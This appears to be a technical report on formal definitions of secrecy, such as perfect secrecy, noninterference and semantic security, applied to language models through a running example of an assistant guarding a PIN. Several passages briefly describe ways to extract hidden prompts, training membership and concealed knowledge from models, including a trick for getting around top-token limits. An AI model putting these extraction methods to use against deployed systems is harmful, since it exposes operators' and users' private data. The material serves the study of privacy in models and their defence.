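# Formal definitions of secrecy for trained models: noninterference, semantic security and measured leakage

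## What it means for a trained model to keep a secret

In computer security and cryptography, a formal definition of secrecy is a mathematical condition on a system that, if met, ensures that someone who watches the system's outputs learns nothing, or nearly nothing, about some protected information. Claude Shannon gave one for ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Later definitions dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. Halpern and O'Neill (2018), in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, trace two of these to the 1980s. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference requires that a classified user cannot affect what an unclassified user sees, and Sutherland's nondeducibility requires that the unclassified user can never rule out any classified state.

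Trained models, neural networks whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules, now hold information that somebody wants to protect. A language model may have medical notes in its training data, a password in its instructions, or knowledge of how to make a weapon. Developers want the model "not to reveal" these things, but that phrase is much vaguer than the older formal definitions of secrecy. It is an open question how far those definitions can make it exact.

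In this report, the secret is the value, record or fact to protect, written S when it is a variable. The observer is whoever sees the model's output and tries to learn the secret. Specifying an observer means stating what they see, what they already know and how much they can compute.

### The model as a randomised function

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The network computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from the text so far. It multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities,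 appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

The same input can therefore lead to many responses, each with its own probability. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, accordingly define a language model as a function that takes a prompt and a context and returns a probability distribution over responses. The context is everything else in the model's input, such as the operator's instructions, retrieved documents or stored notes about the user. Their function treats the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as given. But the weights come out of a random procedure too, which starts from random values and works through the training data. Put together:

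response ~ M(training data, context, prompt)

The sign "~" means "is a random draw from". The observer often chooses the prompt. The secret is in one of the other two arguments, or in something the model has derived from them.

### Three kinds of secret

The kind of secret that researchers have studied most is a *record in the training data*. A model may reproduce a phone number from its training text word for word. It may also behave slightly differently on texts it was trained on, and an observer who can detect the difference learns that a particular text was in the training data. This is called membership inference. Asking whether a record is secret means comparing two training runs, one with the record and one without it.

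A secret can be a *value in the context*, such as a password that an operator writes into the instructions or a user's diary that a personal assistant loads. Such a value need not have affected the weights. The comparison here uses the same model on both sides and changes only the value in its input.

A *learned fact or skill* is harder to handle. Many training texts may support the same fact, so deleting any one of them changes little. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that has learned the user's gender and declines to state it, even when the user asks for it "just between us". During the refusal, the model's internal activity still shows strong signals for "female". Skills are also difficult because the protected answer may not be written down anywhere. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which a model stores particular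 training examples, from inference, in which it works out a sensitive attribute from cues in its input. A model that can tell where a photograph was taken has no stored entry for that photograph to swap for another, so it is not obvious what the comparison should be.

In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy in machine learning from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% concerned either the memorisation of training data or cryptographic protection for chats. Only the remaining 8% covered leaks from context through agents, inference of personal attributes or the gathering of scattered public facts.

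### Four kinds of access

What an observer can learn depends heavily on which part of the computation they see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into black-box (queries and outputs), grey-box (limited internals, such as log-probabilities or hidden activations) and white-box (everything). Their scheme is meant for outside evaluators, and for studying secrecy it helps to split grey-box access in two, which gives four kinds of access: text only, output probabilities, hidden states, and weights.

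An observer with *text only* access sees what a chat window shows. This access reveals more than the replies themselves, because an observer who can ask the same thing many times can count the replies and estimate the probabilities behind them. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026), a membership attack on open-source models that read only the model's continuations of a text was competitive with attacks that had token probabilities, and it beat the best of them in several settings.

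An observer can learn far more from *output probabilities* when the secret is long. Nazir and colleagues tried to reconstruct hidden prompts to Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. Using the probabilities over a series of generation steps, they recovered 51% of the prompts exactly, compared with 21% for an earlier method that uses output text. On a set of programming prompts, the figures were 60% and 17%. They recovered fewer from the later Llama 3 Instruct, about a third. Some providers return only the few most probable tokens, which *Diff Mining* (2026) discusses as an obstacle for auditors. Nazir and colleagues point out that users can get around this limit if the interface lets them boost a chosen token's score. They can search for the smallest boost that puts the token first and calculate its probability from that.

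A language model's hidden states reveal its context completely. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, the usual architecture of language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. "Almost surely" means that exceptions exist only for weight settings that random initialisation followed by ordinary training reaches with probability zero. Deliberate constructions, such as giving two tokens the same internal representation, can still make two prompts produce the same state. The team found no such collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. They also built an algorithm that recovers the input from the hidden states at every position. It tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the state at the first position, then repeats this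 for each later position, using the tokens already recovered. There is still no efficient method that uses only the last state.

*Weights* let an observer run the model on any input and inspect or disturb every internal state. This exposes learned facts to methods that text-only access rules out. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, for instance, describes adding random noise to a model's activations to make it more likely to reveal hidden information. But having the weights does not give an observer everything that weaker kinds of access can. The file contains nothing about a password in someone else's conversation, so a person who has downloaded the model still needs access to that conversation's outputs.

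### Refusals

Many tests of whether a system keeps secrets examine its answers one at a time. Rollings, O'Sullivan and Kulshrestha (2023), in *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering*, built a filter for a question-answering program. The filter sends the user's question to a separate store containing only secrets, and blocks the program's answer if it is too similar to the store's answer. They define a secret as an atomic fact, or a relationship between entities, that the system should not reveal, and they measure secrecy as the proportion of answers containing secrets that the filter catches.

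An output filter is a sensible way to stop a program from reading out a confidential document, but as a measure of secrecy it can miss real leaks and flag false ones. For example, an assistant that holds a number might answer every question about it with "I can't tell you that" if the number is even and "I cannot tell you that" if it is odd. Neither refusal contains the number, but anyone who knows the rule can tell from a single reply whether the number is even. Conversely, a program that prints random digits and has never had access to the number will occasionally print it. A filter would flag that output as a leak, although the program had no information about the number to leak.

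One can judge a refusal from a single answer, but secrecy depends on what the system would have answered if the secret had been different. Shannon made the same point about cipher keys. Only one key is in use once the clerk has picked it, but the enemy does not know which, so "the 'might have been' keys are as important for him as the actual one".

### Entropy, distance and perfect secrecy

Comparing a model's actual answers with those it might have given requires ways to describe uncertainty and difference. Both apply to probability distributions, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

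Entropy measures uncertainty. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) Shannon defined it, for outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has 0. For n possible outcomes, entropy is greatest when all are equally likely, when it equals log₂ n. A random decimal digit has about 3.32 bits, and four of them have about 13.3.

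Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference in probability that they give to the same event, and one can compute it as half the sum of the differences over all outcomes:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Valiant and Wootters (2025), in *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling*, give the example of a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 0.6. The probabilities of heads differ by 0.1, as do those of tails, so the distance is half of (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no outcome is possible under both, as with the two wordings of the refusal above. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different contexts lead to different hidden states, but their proof doesn't show whether the distance between the resulting text distributions is 0.9 or a billionth.

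Shannon could now say what it would mean for an output to give nothing away. A system has perfect secrecy if, for every possible secret s and every possible output o,

P(S = s | output = o) = P(S = s)

The right side is the observer's probability for s before seeing the output, and the left side is their probability afterward. The two must be equal whatever the observer believed at the start. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a PIN is 1234, because people like that number, must still think so after seeing the output. Perfect secrecy therefore allows the observer to have prior information about the secret, as long as the output adds none.

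Bayes' theorem turns this into a condition on the system alone:

P(S = s | output = o) = P(S = s) × P(output = o | S = s) / P(output = o)

Seeing an output leaves every starting belief about the secret unchanged exactly when the system produces each output o with the same probability whichever secret it holds, meaning that P(output = o | S = s) is the same for every s. The total variation distance between its output distributions for any two secrets is then 0. Shannon's smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two keys. Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and key B does the reverse. If a fair coin toss picks the key, an interceptor sees 0 half the time whichever message was sent.

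Shannon showed that a cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages, because the recipient must be able to recover the message. An assistant that talks to strangers has no recipient who must recover the secret, so it could achieve perfect secrecy by ignoring the secret altogether, provided that its work does not require it.

Even under perfect secrecy, the enemy learns that somebody sent a message. Shannon's remedy, given in a footnote, is to count "no message" among the possible messages and encipher that too. Similarly, an assistant that refuses to disclose a PIN reveals that there is one, unless it would respond the same way if there were none.

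### The running example: a PIN and a random number

Suppose an operator gives an assistant a four-digit PIN, chosen uniformly at random from 0000 to 9999, and tells it never to reveal the PIN. A stranger can ask the assistant for a random four-digit number as often as they like. Each time, the assistant picks uniformly and independently from the other 9,999 numbers, so it never prints the PIN. The stranger sees only the assistant's replies, but knows that there is a four-digit PIN and how the assistant chooses its numbers.

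Fairoze and colleagues ran a messier version of this experiment on commercial models, several of which tend to avoid a number they are instructed to protect.

Judged one answer at a time, the assistant keeps the secret, because none of its answers ever contains the PIN. Suppose, though, that its first reply is 4821. The stranger had given 4821 a probability of one in 10,000 and can now rule it out, while the other 9,999 candidates remain equally likely. Perfect secrecy therefore fails, by a very small amount. Sutherland's nondeducibility also fails, because the stranger has ruled something out. Yet an assistant whose replies made one PIN 90% likely and left all the others barely possible would satisfy nondeducibility. Halpern and O'Neill reject all-or-nothing definitions of this sort as too coarse.

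The stranger can rule out 4821 only because they know that the assistant avoids its PIN. Shannon assumed throughout that the enemy knows the system, and called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe". It is hardly pessimistic for a public model, since anybody can give the same model PINs of their own and watch what it does. The example leaves open whether ruling out one candidate in 10,000 should count as a breach, and whether the answer changes if the stranger asks 100,000 times.

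## Noninterference: the secret must not change the output

Noninterference is a condition on how a system behaves, whereas perfect secrecy is a condition on what an observer believes. Its original form does not use probabilities. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced it for computers that several people share. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group can see.

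In their model, the machine is always in one of a set of states. Each command moves it to another state, and an output function gives what each user sees in each state. To test for interference, take any sequence of commands w from all the users and delete every command that came from the secret group. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, calls this purging the sequence. The system is secure if, for every sequence w and every user u in the second group,

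output to u after w = output to u after purge(w)

Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist when the machine starts. If the commands for creating, writing and deleting the file must not interfere with user u, then u's requests for the file must always return the answer that it does not exist, even after someone else has created it and written text to it.

Purging compares a run with secret activity to one without, whereas later definitions usually compare two values of the secret. These later definitions cover both comparisons if they count "no PIN" as a possible value, as Shannon did with "no message".

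Before 1982, most formal models of computer security were sets of access-control rules stating who may read or write which file. Rushby objects that such rules describe a mechanism, so they give no guidance where the mechanism falls short. It is also easy to build a system that follows the rules and is obviously insecure. The rule "Never print the PIN" has the same weakness. The assistant whose refusals differ for even and odd numbers obeys that rule but fails noninterference, because changing the number from 4 to 5 changes the wording.

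### Programs that run once

For a program that takes a secret s and a public input q and produces a public output P(s, q), noninterference requires that

P(s, q) = P(s′, q) for every q and every two secrets s and s′

This leaves open what happens when the program never finishes. Suppose a program loops forever if the PIN starts with 7, and otherwise prints "done". Every run that finishes prints the same thing, but a user who has waited an hour can reasonably guess that the first digit is 7. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes two versions of noninterference that treat this program differently. The termination-insensitive version compares outputs only when both runs finish, so it accepts the program. The termination-sensitive version also requires that either both runs finish or neither does, so it rejects the program. Violations of the termination-sensitive version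 are hard to demonstrate by watching a program run, because no finite wait proves that it will never stop.

A language model ends its reply by sampling an end marker, just as it samples words. The length of the reply is therefore part of the output, and a definition that compares complete replies already covers it. Such a definition does not cover the time the reply takes. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function includes all the information the system gives its users, so if a stranger can time the replies, the specification has to list the delays among the outputs.

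### Systems that make random choices

Requiring equal outputs is the wrong test for a system that makes random choices. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) gives a short program that reads a secret number and a public number, then outputs an arbitrary number no smaller than the public one. The program fails the test because two runs with the same public input can give different outputs. But the secret doesn't affect which outputs are possible. The program therefore meets a weaker condition called generalised noninterference, which requires that for any two runs there is a third with the public inputs and outputs of the first and the secret inputs of the second.

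The weaker condition is too weak once the arbitrary choices have probabilities. When the secret is larger than the public number, Beutner and Finkbeiner's program outputs the public number plus an arbitrary number x. Otherwise it outputs the larger of x and the public number. Suppose the public number is 3 and the program picks x by tossing a fair coin and counting the heads before the first tail. If the secret is larger than 3, the output is 3 only when x is 0, which has probability 1/2. If the secret is at most 3, the output is 3 whenever x is at most 3, which has probability 15/16. An output of 3 is therefore evidence that the secret is at most 3, although it doesn't rule out a larger one.

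The probabilistic form of noninterference closes this gap. If M(s, q) is the random reply of a model that holds the secret s and receives the prompt q, the condition is

Pr[M(s, q) ∈ O] = Pr[M(s′, q) ∈ O]

for every prompt q, every two secrets s and s′, and every set of outputs O. The set might contain one exact reply, or all replies that begin with "I can't". The total variation distance between the two output distributions must be zero, which, by the argument from Bayes' theorem, gives perfect secrecy for each prompt. In a conversation the observer can choose each prompt after reading the earlier replies, so the condition has to hold for every strategy of asking, with O now a set of whole conversations.

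### What an observer cannot rule out

Halpern and O'Neill define secrecy by what an observer knows rather than by how a system behaves. Each agent in their framework has a local state containing all the information available to it. An observer considers a situation possible if it fits the observer's own local state. The holder of a secret maintains total secrecy if every local state the observer could be in is compatible with every local state the holder could be in. The observer then never knows any fact about the holder's state that could have been false.

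Sutherland's nondeducibility describes a system as a set of possible worlds, with a function g that gives the observer's view of each world and a function h that gives the secret part. No information flows if, for any two worlds w and w′, there is a world w″ with g(w″) = g(w) and h(w″) = h(w′), so that every view can occur with every secret. Generalised noninterference is the special case where h picks out the secret inputs.

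Nondeducibility is symmetric, meaning that if one side's view reveals nothing about the other's, the reverse also holds. McLean argues in *Security Models and Information Flow* that this makes it a theory of information sharing rather than information flow. The symmetry causes a problem when secret users are allowed to observe public ones. For example, an assistant's state includes the stranger's messages, which the stranger knows, so the whole state cannot be totally secret from the stranger. Halpern and O'Neill solve this by protecting only a chosen function of the holder's state, such as the PIN.

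They also define secrecy in terms of probability rather than possibility. In their example, Bob types a word and the system shows it to Alice, unless a cosmic ray strikes and makes the system show her a random word. Alice can never rule out any word. But if there are 10,000 equally likely words and a ray strikes 1% of the time, her probability that Bob typed the word she sees rises from 0.0001 to about 0.99. Probabilistic secrecy requires that her probability for each word be the same whatever she sees.

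The calculation for Alice depends on how likely Bob was to type each word, which would differ between a teenager and an adult. Halpern and O'Neill avoid needing these probabilities by using the idea of evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or double-headed, and it lands heads 1,000 times in a row. This is strong evidence that the coin is double-headed, although nobody can say how probable that is without knowing how common such coins are. An observer gets no evidence about a choice if each possible observation has the same probability whichever option was chosen.

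Probabilistic noninterference requires this same equality. Halpern and O'Neill prove that three conditions are equivalent for a system with a secret user and a public user: probabilistic noninterference holds, the public user gets no evidence about the secret user's strategy, and that strategy remains secret under every starting belief that treats the two users' strategies as independent. Noninterference is thus the special case of their account in which the secret is the other user's strategy.

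### Why one transcript cannot show a violation

Clarkson and Schneider call a complete run of a system a trace. Many security rules apply to one trace at a time. For example, an inspector can check the rule "do not write to the network after reading a file" by searching a log for a read followed by a write. Noninterference can't be checked one trace at a time, because whether a trace is acceptable depends on what other traces the system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider named such conditions hyperproperties. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted *systems*, each of which is a set of traces.

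A transcript that contains the PIN may come from a program that picks numbers at random and has no access to the PIN. Conversely, a million refusals from an assistant with one fixed PIN could still encode whether that PIN is odd or even. Detecting this requires changing the PIN and asking again.

For a deterministic program, two runs with the same prompt but different secrets prove a violation if their outputs differ. Clarkson and Schneider use the term 2-safety for conditions that a pair of runs can refute. For a model that samples its replies, two different outputs prove little, since two draws from the same distribution usually differ. Evidence of a violation has to be a difference in output frequencies over many runs with each secret.

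Hyperproperties can also fail when a programmer starts with a loose specification and removes some of the behaviours it permits, as programmers often do. If every permitted run obeyed the rule about files and networks, the remaining runs still do, but secrecy may be lost. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the bit is, so the *possible* outputs are independent of the secret. If a programmer removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. Probabilistic noninterference would have rejected the original system too, because if the three options are equally likely, the system outputs 1 with probability 2/3 when the bit is 1 and 1/3 when it is 0.

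### Two versions for machine learning

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, adapt noninterference to training data. They describe a company that wants to train a code-completion model on all its repositories, although each employee may read only some of them. The dataset consists of m security domains, D = {d₁, …, dₘ}, with one repository in each. An employee's access policy a is the set of domains that the employee may read. Two datasets D and D′ agree for that employee, written D =ₐ D′, if they have the same content in every domain in a. Let M_D(a, x) be the distribution of outputs that a model trained on D gives for the request x. The condition is

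D =ₐ D′ ⇒ M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every x

Under noninterference, if the company rewrote every repository the employee cannot read and retrained the model, the employee would get the same suggestions with the same probabilities. The definition is termination-sensitive, so the hidden repositories also cannot affect where a suggestion ends.

Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, consider groups of readers. Their example is an assistant that helps several colleagues write a document together when only some of them know about a confidential project. Each item d in the dataset D has a label ℓ(d), the set of users who may read it. For a group of users U, the part of the dataset that all of them may read is

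D_U = {d ∈ D : U ⊆ ℓ(d)}

The system is a random function f of a query x, the dataset and the group. It satisfies noninterference if

D_U = D′_U ⇒ Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ O] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ O]

for every group, query, pair of datasets and set of outputs O. Everyone in the group will see the text, so the assistant may draw only on documents that every member could open. For two groups U and V working together, this leaves the overlap D_U ∩ D_V. Adding a colleague can therefore shrink the material available to the assistant but never enlarge it.

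The two formulas treat the randomness of training differently. Wutschitz and colleagues include it in f, so the distribution over both training and answering has to match. Tiwari and colleagues compare the outputs of trained models. Their equation makes sense only if the random choices in training are the same on both sides, because two training runs on identical data usually end with different weights if they start from different random values.

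Noninterference is closely related to differential privacy, which bounds how far one person's data can change the distribution of outputs. Wutschitz and colleagues note that noninterference is equivalent to differential privacy with both parameters set to zero, provided users may read the data they contribute. But Tiwari and colleagues point out that differential privacy limits how much *anyone* can benefit from the protected data, while noninterference lets authorised users benefit in full. They think differential privacy may suit a service with millions of users better, since their own method would need a separate module for each user's data.

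Both definitions rely on correct labels. If someone pastes a paragraph from a secret memo into a document that the whole company can read, a model can quote the paragraph to anybody and still satisfy noninterference. People can also infer unauthorised information from information they are authorised to have, a related problem that Goguen and Meseguer left out of their theory.

### Testing the definition

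The PIN assistant fails noninterference because it prints 4821 with probability 0 if 4821 is the PIN, and with probability 1/9,999 otherwise. The distance between its output distributions for any two PINs is also 1/9,999. That is tiny for one reply, but after 100,000 replies each of the other numbers has appeared about ten times on average, and the probability that the PIN is the only number the stranger has not seen is about 64%.

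Letting the assistant choose from all 10,000 numbers, including the PIN, repairs it. It then satisfies noninterference exactly and prints the PIN about once in every 10,000 replies. An operator might well be alarmed to find the PIN in the logs, but the stranger cannot tell which reply contained it. An instruction never to say the PIN conflicts with keeping it secret, at least when the task is to produce random numbers.

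Any working password checker violates noninterference, because the definition covers every prompt, including the correct guess. Given the guess 4821, the checker answers "yes" with probability 1 if that is the password and 0 if it is not, so the distance between the two distributions is 1, the largest possible. Yet a stranger who guesses wrong learns no more than from one reply by the PIN assistant, since each eliminates a single candidate. Noninterference does not account for how unlikely a correct guess is. An operator who wants to permit the checker's answers has to write the exception into a declassification policy.

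A network can also violate noninterference because its training data is correlated with the secret. Suppose the secret is whether a town's water was contaminated last spring. The training data does not mention it, but does include thousands of local posts, a few of which mention stomach trouble. If the water had been clean, some of those posts would have been different and training would have ended with slightly different weights. The model might then give some word a probability of 0.310000 instead of 0.310001. That difference of one in a million violates the definition, but an observer would need about 200 billion replies before the shift was as large as the ordinary random variation in the word's count.

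Whether this network passes depends on what the comparison holds fixed. If the fact about the water changes but the posts stay the same, the output does not change and the network passes. It fails if the posts change too, as they would have in reality. The two machine-learning definitions hold fixed whatever the user is allowed to read, so the network passes under both if the posts are public.

### Why insist on exactly zero?

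One reason is that an exact guarantee for each reply extends to the whole conversation. Suppose that, whatever the conversation so far, the next reply has the same distribution for every secret. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its replies, each given what came before, so it does not depend on the secret either. A stranger can ask 100,000 questions, choosing each based on the earlier answers, and learn nothing about the secret. By contrast, the PIN assistant's margin of 1/9,999 grew over the same number of questions into a better-than-even chance of exposing the PIN.

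The words "whatever the conversation so far" are essential. In Shannon's cipher with two messages and two keys, neither the key nor the ciphertext alone reveals anything about the message, but together they reveal it completely. Halpern and O'Neill discuss a system with a similar flaw, simplified from one by Wittbold and Johnson. It shows the secret user a random bit y, takes an input bit from that user, and shows the public user a 1 if the two bits differ and a 0 if they match. Any public output is compatible with any secret input. But a malicious program on the secret side can send the public user a 1 by entering the opposite of y, or a 0 by entering y.

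The same problem can arise with trained models. The formula from Wutschitz and colleagues covers one query, but all queries to a trained model share the same randomly produced weights. A guarantee for a whole session therefore requires replacing the single query x with the observer's full strategy for choosing queries.

Exactness also makes proofs easier. Rushby gives a version of what Goguen and Meseguer called an unwinding theorem, which reduces a claim about command sequences of any length to checks on single steps. For each user, one groups the states that look alike to that user, then shows that such states give the user the same output, that the same command takes them to states that also look alike, and that a secret command leaves the user's view unchanged. Security for all sequences follows by induction, because states that look exactly alike still do after each step. If they looked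 only nearly alike, small differences could accumulate.

An exact definition requires no assumptions about the observer's prior beliefs, strategy or computing power, and nobody has to choose a threshold. Wutschitz and colleagues describe how hard choosing one is for differential privacy. In theory, only values of its parameter epsilon up to 1 could be considered meaningful protection, but in practice values up to 10 have mitigated concrete attacks.

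Exact noninterference is a pass-or-fail test. A network whose output changes by one part in a million when the secret changes fails, and so does a program that prints the secret on request. Tiwari and colleagues observe that any part of the training data can affect the output of today's models. An ordinary network trained on all the data will therefore almost always fail with respect to its training records, and its developer cannot use the definition to show that it protects them better than a carelessly built network would. Exact noninterference is best suited to secrets that a system does not need, such as another team's repositories, provided that its designers can prevent those secrets from affecting the output at all.

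Noninterference is badly suited to encryption. Rushby describes a device that encrypts the body of each message before sending it over a network, but leaves the header in plain text because the switches need to read it. The secret side of the device necessarily interferes with the network side, since a different message produces different traffic. Using the probabilistic form of noninterference and choosing keys at random helps only if there are at least as many keys as messages, as Shannon proved. Practical ciphers have far fewer keys, so their output distributions differ from message to message, and they fail noninterference even if no computer could ever detect the difference.

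## Semantic security: no feasible observer can tell the difference

Cryptographers dealt with the problem of practical ciphers by assuming that the observer has limited computing power. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) wanted, among other things, to let people play cards over the telephone. In existing public-key ciphers, anyone could encrypt a message with a published key, but only the key's owner could decrypt it. Those ciphers made it hard to recover a whole message, but poker players need more, because a cipher that hides the exact card may still reveal its suit. Goldwasser and Micali compared such a cipher to a handkerchief over someone's face, which hides their identity from strangers but not from their mother, and lets anybody see their height and hair colour.

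The older ciphers also turned the same message into the same ciphertext every time. An eavesdropper who suspected that a message was "yes" or "no" could encrypt both words with the public key and see which one matched. Goldwasser and Micali added random choices, so that each message has many possible encryptions. In their scheme, the public key contains a large number n, the product of two secret primes, and a suitable number y that is not a square modulo n. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random x and sends x² modulo n for a 0 or yx² modulo n for a 1. The key's owner, who knows the primes, can easily tell squares from non-squares. The security proof assumes that nobody else can do so in a feasible amount of time.

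Under a given key, no number is an encryption of both 0 and 1, so the total variation distance between the two output distributions is 1. The cipher therefore fails noninterference as badly as a program that prints the secret. Any definition that accepts this cipher must depend on whether an observer can use the difference.

### Three guessing games

*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) defines semantic security with three games. In each, a referee draws a message m from a known distribution, and the observer tries to guess f(m), a piece of information about m such as its first letter or whether it mentions a certain name.

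In each of three games, an observer tries to guess f(m), where m is a secret message and f may be any function, even one that no computer could calculate. In Game 1 the observer sees nothing, so the best strategy is to guess the most likely value of f(m). In Game 2 the observer also sees an encryption of m. In Game 3 the observer also chooses f, after studying the public key and before receiving the ciphertext. A cipher is semantically secure if, for every distribution of messages, no feasible observer wins Game 3 noticeably more often than Game 1.

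"Feasible" and "noticeably" are defined in terms of a security parameter k, usually the length of the key. A feasible observer's work grows no faster than some polynomial in k, such as k² or k⁵. The gain over blind guessing must be negligible, meaning that as k grows, the gain eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on for every fixed power of k.

Reyzin's lecture notes *Encryption* give a later version that compares two people. The eavesdropper receives the ciphertext, the public key, the length of the message and some side information h(m). The outsider receives only the length and h(m). For every feasible eavesdropper, there must be a feasible outsider who guesses f(m) correctly nearly as often. Both receive the length because encryption cannot hide it. The side information represents whatever the eavesdropper learned in other ways, such as by watching the recipient's behavior. Encryption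 can meet this definition for any side information because a ciphertext is useless without the key, but no system whose outputs are meant to inform the public can do so.

### The game with two messages

Goldwasser and Micali's other definition, now usually called indistinguishability, is easier to test. The observer looks for two messages, m₀ and m₁, whose encryptions might differ in some recognisable way. The referee tosses a fair coin, encrypts one of the two accordingly and hands over the ciphertext, and the observer guesses which message it contains. Blind guessing is right half the time. The observer's advantage is the amount by which they beat that:

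advantage = Pr[the guess is right] − ½

A cipher passes if every feasible observer's advantage is negligible. *Probabilistic Encryption* proves that any cipher passing this test is also semantically secure. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (1986), an MIT thesis, showed that these two definitions and a third by Andrew Yao are essentially equivalent. *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gives the shortest argument.

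One direction is easy to prove. Suppose an observer can tell encryptions of m₀ and m₁ apart. Let the referee choose between these two messages with equal probability, and let f be 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Someone without the ciphertext guesses f correctly half the time, but the observer does better, so the cipher is not semantically secure.

For the other direction, suppose an eavesdropper can guess f(m) from the ciphertext with probability p + ε, where p is the success rate of the best blind guess. Draw m₀ and m₁ independently and encrypt one of them. The eavesdropper's method now yields a guess β. If β equals f(m₀) and not f(m₁), answer that the ciphertext contains m₀. If it equals f(m₁) and not f(m₀), answer m₁. Otherwise toss a coin. When the ciphertext really contains m₀, β equals f(m₀) with probability at least p + ε. It equals f(m₁) with probability at most p, since the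 eavesdropper has seen nothing that depends on m₁. The same holds with the roles swapped, and a little algebra gives

Pr[right] = ½ + ½ (Pr[β = f(m₀)] − Pr[β = f(m₁)]) ≥ ½ + ε/2

At least one particular pair of messages must do as well as this average, so the cipher fails the two-message test.

Suppose a stranger could use an assistant's replies to guess whether its PIN is odd or even, and was right 60% of the time. Blind guessing is right 50% of the time, so ε is 0.1. The same stranger could then tell two randomly chosen PINs apart 55% of the time, because half of all pairs differ in parity. The stranger is right 60% of the time on those pairs and 50% of the time on the rest.

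This proof needs a feasible way to check whether β equals f(m₀), so Dodis and Ruhl restrict f to functions that have one. They argue that an eavesdropper gains little from a guess it cannot verify. The original proof doesn't need this restriction, but it turns an edge of ε into one of only about ε².

### Simulators

Reyzin's outsider can match the eavesdropper by making a fake ciphertext and applying the eavesdropper's own method to it. The fake can be an encryption of a string of zeros as long as the message, because a feasible eavesdropper cannot distinguish it from the real ciphertext. A procedure that produces such a fake without access to the secret is called a simulator. If one exists, a feasible observer could have generated something indistinguishable to them from what they see, without knowing the secret.

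Kura and Takashima (2026), in *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence*, connect simulators to a standard idea in probability. Let S be the secret part of a system's input, Q the public part, and O what the observer sees. The real system produces O with probabilities that may depend on both S and Q, while a simulator has only Q to work with. A simulator can reproduce O exactly when

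Pr[O | S, Q] = Pr[O | Q]

This is the definition of conditional independence, which means that once Q is known, O carries no further information about S. In Shannon's cipher with two messages and two keys, the simulator tosses a coin.

Kura and Takashima apply their method to chips that leak intermediate values through physical signals. A designer can split a secret number X into two shares, X₀ and X₁, that add up to X but are each random on their own. To add X to another secret Y, the chip adds X₀ to Y₀ and X₁ to Y₁ separately. An observer who measures the first sum learns X₀ + Y₀. A simulator can calculate this sum from X₀ and Y₀ alone, which reveal nothing about X and Y without the other shares. Kura and Takashima prove such claims in a formal logic because researchers have found several mistakes in proofs done by hand.

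The simulator's inputs determine what the observer is allowed to learn. A simulator given only the request can perfectly imitate an assistant that picks from all 10,000 four-digit numbers. The same simulator imitates the original PIN assistant, which avoids its own PIN, with a total variation distance of 1/10,000 per reply. A password checker is different, because a simulator without the password cannot determine when to answer "yes". Letting the simulator consult the checker's yes-or-no answers solves this, but the definition then no longer protects whatever those answers reveal.

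### Noninterference for observers with limited computers

Ordinary encryption fails noninterference because the definition allows the attacker unlimited time and memory, as Laud (2001) points out in *Semantics and Program Analysis of Computationally Secure Information Flow*. Several computer scientists tried to relax the definition while still proving things about programs.

A cash machine lets anyone who finds a lost bank card test whether a given number is its PIN, a query that noninterference forbids. *Verifying secrets and relative secrecy* (Volpano and Smith, 2000) allows such queries and gives a type system, a set of rules that a compiler can check automatically. No program that passes the check can leak a secret in polynomial time, or leak one with more than negligible probability if secrets are long enough and chosen at random.

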